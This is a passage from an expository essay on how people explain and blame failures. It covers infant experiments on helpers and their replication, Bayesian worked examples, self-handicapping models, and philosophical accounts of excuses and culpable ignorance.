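| What the infant saw | Toy she received | More likely cause | Turned to the parent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult makes the green toy work | Green | Infant | 64% |
| An adult makes the green toy work | Yellow | Toy | 21% |
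| One adult succeeds twice and fails twice | Green | Toy | 32% |
| Two adults each succeed once and fail once | Green | Toy | 29% |
| One adult succeeds twice, another fails twice | Green | Infant | 68% |

This is a simple version of Kelley's test. In the last row, success depends on who presses the button. In the two rows above it, the same person gets different results, so the toy is probably unreliable.

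A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose the toy is either faulty, and works half the time for anyone, or sound, and always works for people with the knack but never for anyone else. Suppose also that each person has a 50% chance of having the knack. If the toy is faulty, the results in the last row have a probability of 1/32, because there were five presses, counting the infant's own failure once, and each had a 1/2 chance of turning out as it did. If the toy is sound, the probability is 1/8, because the results depend only on whether each of three people has the knack. An infant who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now think there is an 80% chance that she failed because she lacks the knack. That chance would be zero if she had seen the same adult both succeed and fail.

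In the yellow-toy condition, the evidence is less informative because both the person pressing the button and the toy have changed. Gweon and Schulz argue that infants there relied on a prior. The infant presses the button much as the adult did, but her toy is obviously different, so the toy is the more plausible cause of the failure.

The first experiment alone would be weak evidence. Its percentages come from 9 of 14 infants and 3 of 14, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Infants who received the adult's toy may also have thought that it had broken and wanted a parent to mend it. The second experiment reduces both problems. Every infant had the same toy and had seen it fail equally often, and 13 of 19 turned to a parent when the adults' results differed, compared with 11 of 36 in the other two conditions. A difference that large would arise by chance only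 about once in a hundred experiments.

These infants may not have been distinguishing ignorance from incompetence. Handing the toy to a parent makes sense whether the infant doesn't know where to press or can't press hard enough. The parent could find out which by showing the infant the right spot and letting her try again.

### Easy refusals and mistaken help

Toddlers also seem to consider how hard it would have been to help. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), Julian Jara-Ettinger, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz showed toddlers two puppets, one of which could work a toy easily while the other took more time and effort. The toddlers preferred the more competent puppet. After both puppets refused to help, the toddlers still preferred the competent one but judged the less competent one nicer.

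The naive utility calculus predicts this, because the competent puppet refused the smaller favour. If the toddlers had only been choosing a favourite, they should have given the same answer to both questions. But they may have thought the less competent puppet was nicer because it had worked harder, rather than because it had a better excuse. An experimenter could test this by having a third puppet work just as hard at an unrelated task and then refuse to do something easy.

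A helper can also fail through a false belief. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed 15-month-olds a puppet bear that repeatedly chose one of two toys, each in its own box, while two rabbits watched. Two hands then swapped the toys while the bear was away. When the bear came back, one rabbit opened the box that now held the bear's favourite toy, and the other opened the box that used to hold it.

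If the rabbits had watched the swap, the one that produced the bear's favourite toy was being helpful. If they had been away, neither knew about the swap, so a rabbit that wanted to help would open the favourite toy's old box and reveal the wrong toy. After seeing the rabbits watch the swap, 17 of 22 toddlers reached for the one that had produced the favourite toy. After seeing them miss it, 19 of 24 reached for the one that had produced the wrong toy. The toddlers seemed to prefer the rabbit that meant to help, even when it produced the wrong toy.

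Woo and Spelke tested several other explanations. The boxes had been transparent when the rabbits saw the swap and opaque when they did not, so toddlers might have lost track of what the bear wanted. The second experiment therefore used opaque boxes for everyone. It took place over video calls, so the researchers measured how long toddlers looked at each rabbit instead of which one they reached for. Toddlers spent 58% of this time looking at the well-meaning rabbit when it knew about the swap and 57% when it did not.

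Toddlers who could not follow the rabbits' beliefs might also have liked the mistaken rabbit because it copied the bear, opening the box the bear had always gone to. In the third experiment, the hands swapped the toys in front of the rabbits and swapped them back after the rabbits had left. The well-meaning rabbit now opened a box the bear had never approached, and toddlers again looked at that rabbit 58% of the time.

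The toddlers may have expected a helpful rabbit to go wherever it had last seen the toy, without thinking of the rabbit as believing anything. An observer could use that rule to excuse many honest mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the rabbit had a false belief for another reason, such as being misled by the bear.

The results are also surprising next to those of older children. Woo and Spelke review decades of research in which children under four, asked to judge someone aloud, are harsh about bad outcomes even when the person meant well. One explanation is that toddlers understand intentions and beliefs early but cannot yet put that understanding into words. However, some of the best evidence for this early understanding has not replicated. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated a well-known experiment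 on whether two-year-olds look ahead to where a mistaken person will search. Two of the original researchers took part, and the team tested 160 children. Only about half looked to the right place even when they did not have to consider what the person believed, so the method could not test whether they understood beliefs. Woo and Spelke suggest that toddlers follow beliefs better when those beliefs affect how someone treats others, which would explain why their own experiments worked.

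### Helpers, hinderers and replication

The preference for well-meaning rabbits fits with research that Kiley Hamlin and colleagues began in 2007. They showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and infants preferred the one that helped. Hamlin and others later reported that ten-month-olds favoured a puppet for giving another the toy it liked only if the puppet had been able to see that preference, so infants of that age seemed to judge helpers by what the helpers knew.

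Other laboratories have often failed to find infants' basic preference for helpers. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated an experiment in which one puppet helps another to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but neither repetition found a preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (2020) describes mixed results, including a successful replication with a scene about a dropped ball and a study in which six-month-olds preferred the helpful character in one scene and the unhelpful one in another.

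In 2022, Woo and Spelke still thought the overall evidence that infants prefer helpers was good. The preference had appeared in a meta-analysis, and according to another analysis, a real but imperfect preference would produce about as many failed replications as researchers had seen. Their view was reasonable while the failures came from small samples.

This claim became harder to maintain when Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) published *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and the results include 567 of them. In the hill scene, 49% preferred the helper. In a comparison scene, where characters pushed an inanimate object up or down, 56% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the hill scene with a climber,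 the margin of error on the first figure would be about six percentage points, which rules out a preference as strong as 75%.

Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than researchers had thought, develops later or does not exist. However, their study used only one scene and one main measure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a preference in slightly older infants who saw the dropped-ball scene. The paper suggests that this scene may produce a larger effect and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. But these infants did not reliably evaluate characters that were sometimes helpful and sometimes not.

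To prefer the helper on the hill, infants must see that the climber is trying to get up, understand that a push helps it, come to like the character that pushed, and reach for that character. If any step fails, about half will choose the helper, so the null result does not show that infants misunderstand failed attempts. It also has little bearing on Behne and colleagues' experiment, where infants reacted to an adult withholding a toy from them and did not choose between two characters. Marsh's study supports Behne and colleagues' result at nine months. The experiments on finishing failed actions and on broken toys did not measure a preference for helpers either.

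Dunfield and Kuhlmeier's result is somewhat more open to doubt, because their toddlers did choose between two people. But those toddlers were about a year older than the infants in the multi-laboratory study and had interacted with both women themselves. The toddlers in *Not So Innocent* were also older than those infants, and they judged a refusal rather than a shove.

The null result casts most doubt on the claim that ten-month-olds judge helpers by what the helpers know, since it is hard to see how infants could do this reliably if they have no preference for helpers. Woo and Spelke's experiments depend on the same preference, and their toddlers were about the age at which Schlingloff and colleagues found none. But Woo and Spelke stated their methods and analyses in advance, found the effect in three experiments, and saw the preference switch from one rabbit to the other when the rabbits'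 knowledge changed. A general liking for one puppet or one box would not produce that switch. Still, they tested only 118 toddlers in all, so their result needs a test in other laboratories as large as the one that failed to replicate the hill experiment.

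## Why observers disagree about the same failure

Two adults can see the same failure, reason correctly and still explain it differently. In the late-report example, the observer concluded from the colleague's question about the deadline that she probably had not known it. Suppose a second observer has worked with her for years and often seen her put off jobs she dislikes, so his priors are 0.05 for ignorance, 0.15 for inability and 0.80 for unwillingness. He agrees with the first observer that she would ask with probability 0.5 if she did not know the deadline and 0.1 otherwise.

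| Explanation | First observer, before | First observer, after | Second observer, before | Second observer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know | 20% | 56% | 5% | 21% |
| Could not | 30% | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| Did not want to | 50% | 28% | 80% | 67% |

Neither observer has made a mistake. Her question makes the odds of ignorance over unwillingness five times as high for both, but the first observer started at two to five and the second at one to sixteen. Another clue of the same strength, such as a calendar in which she had entered the wrong date, would raise the second observer's probability of ignorance to 57%, so with enough evidence the two would agree.

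The two observers might still disagree if they interpret the clue differently. Perhaps the second observer thinks that an unwilling colleague would be just as likely to ask the question in order to look busy, and gives it a probability of 0.5 in that case too. He then goes from 80% to 91% sure that she did not want to write the report, while the first observer goes from 50% to 28%.

Observers can also disagree because they have seen different evidence, have different ideas of how hard the task was, or need the explanation for different purposes.

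### Priors about a husband or wife

People have prior beliefs about groups, such as welfare recipients, as well as about individuals they know. Couples are a useful case because each partner has had years to form an opinion of the other. If a husband forgets a dinner, his wife may blame pressure at work or decide that he does not care.

In 1976, Bruce Orvis, Harold Kelley (who devised the test described earlier) and Deborah Butler asked student couples for examples of behaviour that the partners explained differently. According to *Attribution in Relationships*, when the behaviour had bad results, people excused themselves and blamed their partners. Later research suggests that this happens mainly in unhappy couples. Kimmes, Durtschi and colleagues studied 767 German married couples in *The Role of Pessimistic Attributions in the Association Between Anxious Attachment*. They note that research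 has consistently linked spouses' explanations to their satisfaction, but that little is known about where these habits of explanation come from.

Harsh explanations may cause unhappiness or result from it. *The impact of attributions in marriage* (1987) followed 34 couples for about a year. Wives' explanations of marital difficulties and of their husbands' bad behaviour predicted the wives' satisfaction a year later, even after allowing for their initial satisfaction. Husbands' explanations did not predict their own later satisfaction, and initial satisfaction did not predict later explanations for either spouse. This favours the first possibility, at least for wives. But with only 34 couples, a correlation weaker than about 0.34 would not be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of satisfaction on explanations.

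*How Hostile Attribution Bias Affects Attachment Anxiety/Avoidance and Relationship Satisfaction* surveyed 427 people in Britain, China and New Zealand. Those who more readily saw hostile intent in ambiguous behaviour were less satisfied with their relationships. The survey measured both at the same time, so it can't show whether one caused the other. It may also have measured a general suspicion of people rather than of partners, because one of its scenarios was about a friend who drops out of a trip. The Chinese sample is useful because most of the evidence on how partners explain each other's behaviour comes from Western, individualistic societies, as *Relationship Attributions Are Not Universal* (2026) points out.

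Even if unhappy spouses give harsher explanations, those explanations may be correct. If a husband has stopped caring about his wife, she will probably be dissatisfied, and she will be right to explain the forgotten dinner by his lack of desire. To test for bias, researchers would have to compare spouses' explanations with the real reasons for the behaviour.

### What the person who failed knows

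The colleague with the late report has evidence that neither observer has, since she knows whether she had the right date and how hard she tried. In 1971, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people tend to explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by character. This became a standard textbook finding, but Malle's 2006 meta-analysis found almost no support for it. Once he corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average difference was zero. For decades, researchers had cited a handful of supportive studies and overlooked many that found no difference or the opposite pattern.

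The average doesn't show that the direction of the difference depends on whether the event is negative or positive. Malle found that people tend to explain their own failures by the situation more than an observer would, as predicted, but claim more of the credit for their successes.

That looks like the self-serving bias. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) describes this as giving more internal, lasting and wide-ranging causes for good events than for bad ones. According to Coalson's undergraduate thesis, the paper combined 266 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02), a difference of nearly one standard deviation between explanations of good and bad events. The bias is weaker in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. It also appears among athletes explaining real wins and losses.

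Some of this difference may be reasonable. A student who has revised for six weeks has good reason to expect to pass. Her work is enough to explain a pass, but if she fails, she has to look for another explanation, such as an unfair question. An observer who did not see her revising has less reason to look for such an explanation.

The measure also provides little information about which of the three explanations people prefer for their own failures. "I'm no good at statistics" and "I didn't bother to revise" both give an internal cause, but only the first attributes the failure to a lack of competence, so a student who wants to seem clever might readily offer the second.

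### How hard the task was

Two observers with the same opinion of the colleague can explain the missing report differently if they disagree about how hard it was to write. Suppose both think there was an 80% chance that she wanted to write it, and no chance that she would have sent it if she didn't. One of them has never written such a report and thinks that someone who wanted to would fail only 5% of the time. The other has written several and puts the figure at 50%. When no report arrives, the first is 83% sure that she did not want to write it, and the second is only 33% sure.

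People do not always allow for a task's difficulty, even when they have information about it. A Lumen Learning textbook describes a quiz in which Joe made up the five hardest questions he could from his own obscure knowledge, and Stan could answer only one. Students rated Joe as significantly more intelligent than Stan, although anyone can seem well informed when they choose the questions.

Participants in the trivia studies by Mercier and colleagues did much better, estimating the difficulty of questions very accurately. A difference between the tasks might explain this. To judge Joe and Stan fairly, the observer has to notice that the questions are hard and also remember that Joe left out every question he could not answer himself.

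### What the verdict is for

Observers who agree on how likely each explanation is may still act differently, because a wrong judgment harms some of them more than others. Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, distinguish two errors: blaming bad motives for a mistake that came from ignorance or poor thinking, and the reverse. People who worry about exploitation become quicker to see bad motives, and people who need cooperation become slower.

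This can be put as a threshold. An observer who wants to keep the expected cost of error as low as possible should treat the colleague as unwilling if:

P(unwilling) > cost of wrongly suspecting her / (cost of wrongly suspecting her + cost of wrongly trusting her)

Suppose the first observer is choosing someone to handle the firm's largest contract, and wrongly trusting her would be nine times as bad as wrongly suspecting her. His threshold for acting on his suspicion is 10%, so he should choose somebody else even though he thinks there is only a 28% chance that she was unwilling. Suppose the second observer is a friend deciding whether to confront her, and wrongly suspecting her would be nine times as bad as wrongly trusting her. His threshold is 90%, so he should keep quiet although he is 67% sure that she was unwilling. Anyone who saw only what the two men did would wrongly conclude that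 the first was more convinced of her unwillingness.

The purpose can also affect the probabilities themselves, since people who want to blame someone tend to credit her with more control.

### Choosing a handicap

The person who fails also cares how others explain the failure, and may try to influence their explanation in advance. A student who goes out the night before an exam can blame a bad mark on tiredness, and will look especially clever if she gets a good one. Psychologists call this self-handicapping. It relies on Kelley's discounting and augmentation principles, but it also makes her more likely to fail. Xiang and colleagues use a signalling model to show when the risk is worth taking.

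In the model, a person with competence c attempts a task of difficulty d. Before she starts, she chooses γ, the share of her competence that she will be able to use, where 1 means no handicap. Her chance of success is:

P(success | c, γ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(γc − d − b)))

Here k sets how steeply the chance rises with usable competence, and b shifts the curve. A naive observer sees the handicap and the result, but does not consider that she may have chosen the handicap to impress him. He applies Bayes' rule:

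P(c | result, γ) ∝ P(result | c, γ) × P(c)

She anticipates this, and values each possible handicap as follows:

Value of γ = w × (the competence she expects him to see in her) + (1 − w) × P(success)

The weight w is 1 if she cares only about looking competent and 0 if she cares only about succeeding. A sophisticated observer knows that she chose the handicap. Before considering the result, he asks what sort of person would choose it, and replaces the prior P(c) with P(c | γ).

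Xiang and colleagues tested the model with an imaginary game show in which contestants answer 20 general knowledge questions. Each contestant chooses whether all 20 answers count or only a random 10, and she needs 8 correct answers among those counted to pass. Choosing 10 is a handicap, but it does not involve trying any less, because she still has to answer all 20 questions. The judges learn only how many answers counted and whether she passed.

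To see who gains in a simplified version, suppose that every score from 0 to 20 is equally likely and that exactly half of a contestant's correct answers fall among the 10. She then needs a score of at least 8 to pass on 20 answers and at least 16 to pass on 10. A naive judge's best estimate is the average of the scores that fit the result. The last column gives participants' average competence ratings when they played naive judges in the first experiment.

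| Result | Scores that fit | Best estimate | As a percentage | Participants' rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on 10 answers | 16 to 20 | 18 | 90% | 84 |
| Passed on 20 answers | 8 to 20 | 14 | 70% | 74 |
| Failed on 10 answers | 0 to 15 | 7.5 | 38% | 35 |
| Failed on 20 answers | 0 to 7 | 3.5 | 18% | 17 |

The weakest and strongest contestants gain from handicapping themselves, while those who are just good enough to pass lose. A contestant who would score 7 or less fails either way, but the handicap raises the judge's estimate from 3.5 to 7.5. One who would score 16 or more passes either way, and the handicap raises the estimate from 14 to 18. Anyone in between would fail only with the handicap, which lowers the estimate from 14 to 7.5.

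Each of the two experiments had 200 participants, who first played naive judges and then decided whether contestants of different abilities should take the handicap. In the first experiment, where contestants wanted to look competent, participants tended to choose the handicap for those who got 0% to 30% or 80% to 100% of practice questions right, but not for those in between. In the curve that Xiang and colleagues fitted, the probability of choosing the handicap was about 87% for the weakest contestant, 28% near the middle and 69% for the strongest. In the second experiment, where contestants only wanted to pass, participants mostly avoided the handicap. Xiang and colleagues also tried a model in which people always hide their ability and one in which only weak people do, but neither produced the U-shaped curve.

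Participants then judged the contestants again, knowing that they had been free to choose. If every contestant followed the best strategy and the judges knew it, only someone with a score of 7 or less would fail on 10 answers. The judges' estimate of her score would then drop from 7.5 to 3.5, and the handicap would not help her. Participants lowered their ratings of contestants who failed on 10 answers by only 3 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 7 in the second, compared with 20 in the simplified version.

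A smaller drop makes sense, because participants' own choices for the contestants had been less consistent than the best strategy. The design makes the size of the drop hard to interpret, though. The rating sliders started at participants' earlier answers, which may have discouraged large changes. But participants had also just answered questions about what weak and strong contestants should choose, which may have prompted some to make a change they would not otherwise have thought of.

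The difference between naive and sophisticated observers might explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether self-handicapping works. In a 1991 study by Luginbuhl and Palmer, participants watched a student refuse several invitations to a film the night before an exam. When his grade was the same, participants who then saw him give in thought he was slightly more competent than participants who didn't see him give in. His reluctance made it look unlikely that he was preparing an excuse. In a 1995 study by Rhodewalt and others, participants listened to people making excuses while doing a task, and generally thought less of those people's ability, except when they expected to meet the person and the excuse was anxiety or medication, which are hard to control.

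Xiang and colleagues' model reproduces both results, but this only weakly supports the model because they set several of its parameters by hand. They also used each study's design to decide which participants to treat as naive, and they did this after the study's results had been published.

Even a successful handicap may harm the student's reputation, because other studies have found that people who handicap themselves can seem less reliable. She keeps observers from concluding that she lacks ability by giving them reason to think she didn't try. The experiments that Weiner reviewed showed that people punish failure most when they think the person was able but didn't try.

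Someone can also feign incompetence to hide a lack of desire. A man who hates cooking may burn dinner so that his flatmates stop asking him to cook. The flatmates could test this by checking whether he also burns dinner when he has a date. Ballantyne and Ditto describe a similar danger in disputes, where a person with bad motives may pretend to be ill-informed. They support this with an argument, not an experiment, but the logic is the same as in self-handicapping, because the person gives up some reputation for competence to protect a reputation that matters more.

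### Hanlon's razor

Such a pretence works best on people who follow Hanlon's razor, the maxim "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." Ballantyne and Ditto define both terms broadly. Stupidity includes being misinformed, reasoning badly and not paying attention, while malice includes selfishness, prejudice and lack of compassion. Even so, the maxim does not cover every failure. A colleague who was in hospital on Friday, or who put her children before the report, was neither stupid nor malicious.

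The main argument for the razor is that people are too quick to see bad motives. Ballantyne and Ditto cite research by Glenn Reeder and others in which people attributed self-interest and other bad motives to those who disagreed with them on moral and political questions. In experiments by Joel Walmsley and Cathal O'Madagain, participants who knew that somebody had both a good and a bad motive tended to expect the person to act on the bad one. If observers make this mistake often, a rule against assuming bad motives could make them more accurate. But Ballantyne and Ditto knew of no research on the razor itself. Much of their evidence also comes from moral and political conflict, so it gives less reason to apply the razor to a late report.

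Whether Hanlon's razor improves accuracy depends partly on base rates. When a failure is equally likely given stupidity or malice, always choosing stupidity is usually right only if stupidity is the more common cause. It may well be the more common cause of missed deadlines, but Ballantyne and Ditto doubt that this holds for disputes in general, because one side may simply be right and have made no error to explain. Some errors also have both causes. Ballantyne and Ditto give the example of Richard Nixon's order to break into the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist, which was plausibly both stupid and bad.

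The explanation also depends on how much behaviour the observer tries to explain at once. Suppose 90% of landlords make only honest mistakes with the rent, which favour them half the time, and 10% cheat, always in their own favour. After one mistake in the landlord's favour, there is an 82% chance that he is honest. After five in a row, the chance is 22%. A tenant who applied Hanlon's razor to each mistake separately would find an adequate innocent explanation every time and never suspect the landlord.

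Some people value the razor because it makes them more charitable, even if less accurate. Joe Biden told Yale students in 2015 that early in his Senate career he was disgusted with Jesse Helms for opposing a bill to help disabled people. A colleague then told him that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled teenager. Biden concluded that he should question other politicians' judgment but not their motives, because it is hard to reach agreement with people after attacking their motives. Ballantyne and Ditto accept that this makes cooperation easier, but point out that a person who never suspects bad motives is easy to exploit. They think observers should adjust to the circumstances rather than have a fixed preference for either explanation.

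The razor also fails if the observer cannot think of the innocent explanation. People tend to assume that others know what they know. A manager who announced a new deadline at a meeting may forget that a colleague was away that day. When her report is late, he applies the razor and looks for an honest mistake, but he cannot see how she could have made one and concludes that she did not care. Ballantyne and Ditto call this a "method blind spot" and advise talking to the other person. If the manager asks her why, she may lie, but she may also tell him that she missed the meeting.

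## Ignorance, incapacity and unwillingness as excuses

If the manager asks the colleague why her report is late, she may say that she had the wrong date, that her laptop broke, or that she did not feel like writing it. Most people would accept the wrong date or the broken laptop as an excuse, unless she could easily have checked the date or replaced the laptop. Saying that she did not feel like it would not excuse her, because she would be admitting that she chose not to write it. She could still try to justify refusing, for example if management wanted the report to mislead customers, but then she would be defending her decision rather than excusing it.

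Excuses matter because blame involves more than working out who caused what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes it as a response, such as resentment or a rebuke, to something bad about a person or their behaviour. Philosophers have asked when ignorance and inability should cancel that response, and psychologists have studied when they do so in practice.

### Force and ignorance in Aristotle

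In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people deserve praise and blame for voluntary acts, and that an act is involuntary if it comes about by force or because of ignorance. He counts an act as forced only if its cause lies outside the agent and the agent contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone away. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship is not forced in this sense, because he decides to do it. Aristotle thinks the captain's act is closer to voluntary, and that any sensible person would do the same.

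For Aristotle, ignorance makes an act involuntary only if it concerns the circumstances, such as who the other person is or what a drink will do. One of his examples is a person who gives somebody a drink to save his life but kills him. Ignorance of right and wrong is no excuse, and Aristotle thinks it is what makes people bad. He also expects the agent to regret the act on learning the truth. When a drunk doesn't know what he is doing, Aristotle attributes his behaviour to the drink rather than to ignorance. He mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, since they could have stayed sober.

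Aristotle treats inability in a similar way. He says that people pity a man born blind but blame one who went blind through drinking. On this view, which is close to Weiner's idea of controllability, neither ignorance nor inability excuses a person who brought it on himself.

### Pleas that deny ill will

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) offers a reason excuses work. If somebody treads on a man's hand, it may hurt just as much whether it was done by accident or out of contempt, but he will resent it far more if it was contempt. Strawson concluded that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that an act reveals.

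Someone who says "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" denies that the act showed ill will, but still treats the agent as a responsible adult. Someone who says "He's only a child" is asking people not to expect from him the regard they would expect from an adult, and someone who says "He wasn't himself" is asking for this temporarily. Philosophers now call the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* applies this distinction to ignorance. Small children may be unable to recognise moral reasons at all, whereas an adult who can recognise them may lack a piece of information.

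On Strawson's account, an excuse works by explaining a failure without implying disregard. If the colleague's laptop broke, the manager can no longer treat the failure as evidence that the colleague did not care, whereas "I didn't feel like it" confirms his suspicion. A good reason can also show that a deliberate failure involved no disregard, as it would if Elena missed her exam to take her brother to hospital.

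### The regress of culpable ignorance

The philosopher Holly Smith discussed a harder case in 1983. A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He meant well, but he would have known the danger if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Most people would say he should have known.

Michael Zimmerman (a philosopher, not the Zimmerman who repeated the box-lifting study) argued in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that this charge is hard to support. Applied to the doctor, his argument goes roughly as follows:

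1. If the doctor did not know that he was doing wrong, he is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. He is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for something earlier that led to it, such as leaving the journal unread.
3. When he left it unread, he either knew that this was wrong or did not.
4. If he did not know, the first two steps apply to that omission as well.
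5. He is therefore to blame only if, at some point in the chain, he did something that he knew to be wrong.

Often there is no such point. The doctor may have put the journal aside because he expected it to contain nothing new. Zimmerman concluded that people are to blame far less often than others suppose.

Gideon Rosen extended the argument in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) to ignorance of right and wrong, which Aristotle had refused to excuse. Rosen describes a slave owner in the ancient Near East, where hardly anyone questioned slavery. If the man made every inquiry he thought he ought to make, Rosen argues, he is not to blame for believing slavery is permissible or for acting on that belief. A year later, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, Rosen added that observers can rarely tell when someone knowingly does wrong. Someone who seems to act against his better judgment may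 have briefly persuaded himself that the act was fine. If observers cannot rule that out, they should seldom be confident that anyone is to blame for anything.

Defenders of blame for negligence reject the second step. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* calls an act reckless if the agent knows it carries an unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she does not know but should. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that people can fairly be blamed for negligence if they had normal capacities and a fair chance to use them. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), describes a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, is distracted by a dispute there, and forgets the dog. She never knowingly does anything wrong, but Sher holds her responsible because the lapse came from her own psychology and fell below a standard that applied to her.

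This reply requires a standard for what a person should have known. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* describes a dispute among legal scholars over whether that standard should be what anyone could reasonably be expected to know in the situation, or should be adjusted for the particular person. Adjusting fully for the mother's distraction would excuse her, since anyone that distracted would also have forgotten. But making no adjustment would mean condemning people for failing to notice things they were unable to notice.

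Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and others reject the first step instead. Like Strawson, they think blame depends on the quality of a person's will, meaning how much she cares about what matters morally. The slave owner is to blame if he is indifferent to his slaves' suffering, whatever he believes about slavery. This seems right about him, but it does not settle whether the mother is to blame, since she may love her dog. Angela Smith pointed out in 2005 that forgetting a close friend's birthday can show how little someone cares. But some lapses don't show a lack of care, and justifying blame for those requires Hart's or Sher's reply.

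Ordinary people's judgments give the quality-of-will view some support. In *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, participants' judgments of an ignorant person's responsibility depended on how much effort that person would have needed to find out the truth. The paper suggests that skipping an easy check, like refusing a small favour, is stronger evidence of not caring about others than skipping a hard one. However, it also cites a study in which difficulty did not excuse people who failed to find out, so this result needs more testing.

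Some people deliberately avoid finding things out. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan review how observers blame such people, and propose that the blame depends on inferences about what the person really knew, what could have happened otherwise and what sort of person would rather not know.

### The questions people ask before blaming

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes a "path model", in which people judge blame by asking a series of questions. The observer notices that something has violated a norm and asks whether a person caused it. If so, the answer to the next question determines which of two paths the observer takes.

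| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did she do it intentionally? | He considers her reasons | He considers her obligation |
| Intentional path: did her reasons justify it? | Little blame | Most blame |
| Unintentional path: should she have prevented it? | He considers her capacity | Little or no blame |
| Unintentional path: could she have prevented it? | Blame | Little or no blame |

Many experiments show that people blame intentional violations more than unintentional ones, and children do so by about age five. Selfish or vengeful goals usually increase the blame for an intentional violation, while self-defence or a greater good reduces it. Children learn these distinctions gradually between five and nine.

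The evidence on obligation is thinner, because most experimental stories involve someone who obviously should have prevented the harm. In research that Hamilton reported in 1986, people blamed those in higher positions more for bad results, apparently because they expected more of them. Malle and colleagues think observers usually consider obligation before capacity, since it takes less information to establish and there is no point in asking whether someone could have prevented a thing that was not her job. (Whether an inability also cancels the duty is a separate dispute.)

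In this model, capacity includes being able to foresee the event and being able to stop it. Ignorance and incompetence are therefore both a lack of capacity, although they call for different remedies. In one study, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to the seat belts he could have told people to use.

Lack of desire can appear on either path. If the colleague decided not to write the report, the manager considers her reasons. If she forgot because she did not care, her failure was unintentional, and he considers whether she should and could have remembered. In the path model, he does not directly judge how much she cared, which is what matters most to Strawson.

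Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the questions by telling participants about a bad event and letting them ask whatever they liked. Most asked who or what had caused it. Participants who already knew that a person had caused it mainly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional asked about reasons. When the event was unintentional, participants asked many questions about prevention, but they also asked about background details and other people's involvement, so the evidence for that part of the order is less clear. In another version, the experimenters offered pieces of information, and participants accepted them in the predicted order even when they had only two seconds to decide.

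Monroe and Malle tested the division of blame judgments into an intentional and an unintentional path. They told participants, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. An observer who then learns that Eric could have prevented it stays on the unintentional path, while one who learns his reason for doing it switches to the intentional path. Participants took longer to revise their blame when they had to switch paths, even in a follow-up where such switches were common.

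These studies show what people want to know when they start with very little information. In ordinary life, an observer often learns several things at once. For example, "He forgot his wife's birthday" implies that the failure was unintentional and that he had an obligation to remember. Malle and colleagues allow for such shortcuts in their model, which makes it more realistic but harder to refute, because an observer who seems to skip a question may already know the answer.

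### When the wish to blame comes first

Mark Alicke thinks people often start from blame. In his culpable control model, an observer immediately reacts to the person or the outcome, then interprets the evidence to fit that reaction. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, call this "blame validation". A manager who already dislikes the colleague might decide she must have seen the email about the deadline.

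In an experiment Alicke published in 1992, a driver causes an accident while speeding home. Participants thought he was more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. The accident was the same in both stories, so Alicke argued that participants' disapproval of the driver had distorted their view of what caused it. Malle and colleagues reply that a man hiding cocaine might well drive faster or pay less attention. Alicke did not ask participants about this, so his results fit both interpretations.

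In another set of studies, a homeowner shoots a man he finds going through his daughter's dresser. Participants blamed the homeowner less if the man was a burglar with a long criminal record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend collecting some clothes. They also thought the homeowner had been more negligent if he shot the boyfriend, and Alicke's group suggested that they were justifying blame they already felt. But in the studies that included a version with an unidentified victim, participants blamed the homeowner about as much as they did for shooting the boyfriend. Learning about the burglar's record had therefore reduced blame, which is odd if people are driven mainly by a wish to blame.

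Alicke and Zell (2009) tried to keep the person's character separate from the accident. Participants blamed a man more for accidentally punching a woman if he had been rude to a policeman and mean to a friend than if he had been polite and kind. Malle and colleagues object that participants might reasonably doubt that the rude man had made an honest mistake. Nadler (2012) found that character affected blame when each participant read about one person, but not when participants compared two people of different character who caused the same harm. She concluded that people correct the bias once they notice it. Participants may also have realised that character had not caused the accident, because they saw two very different people cause the same one.

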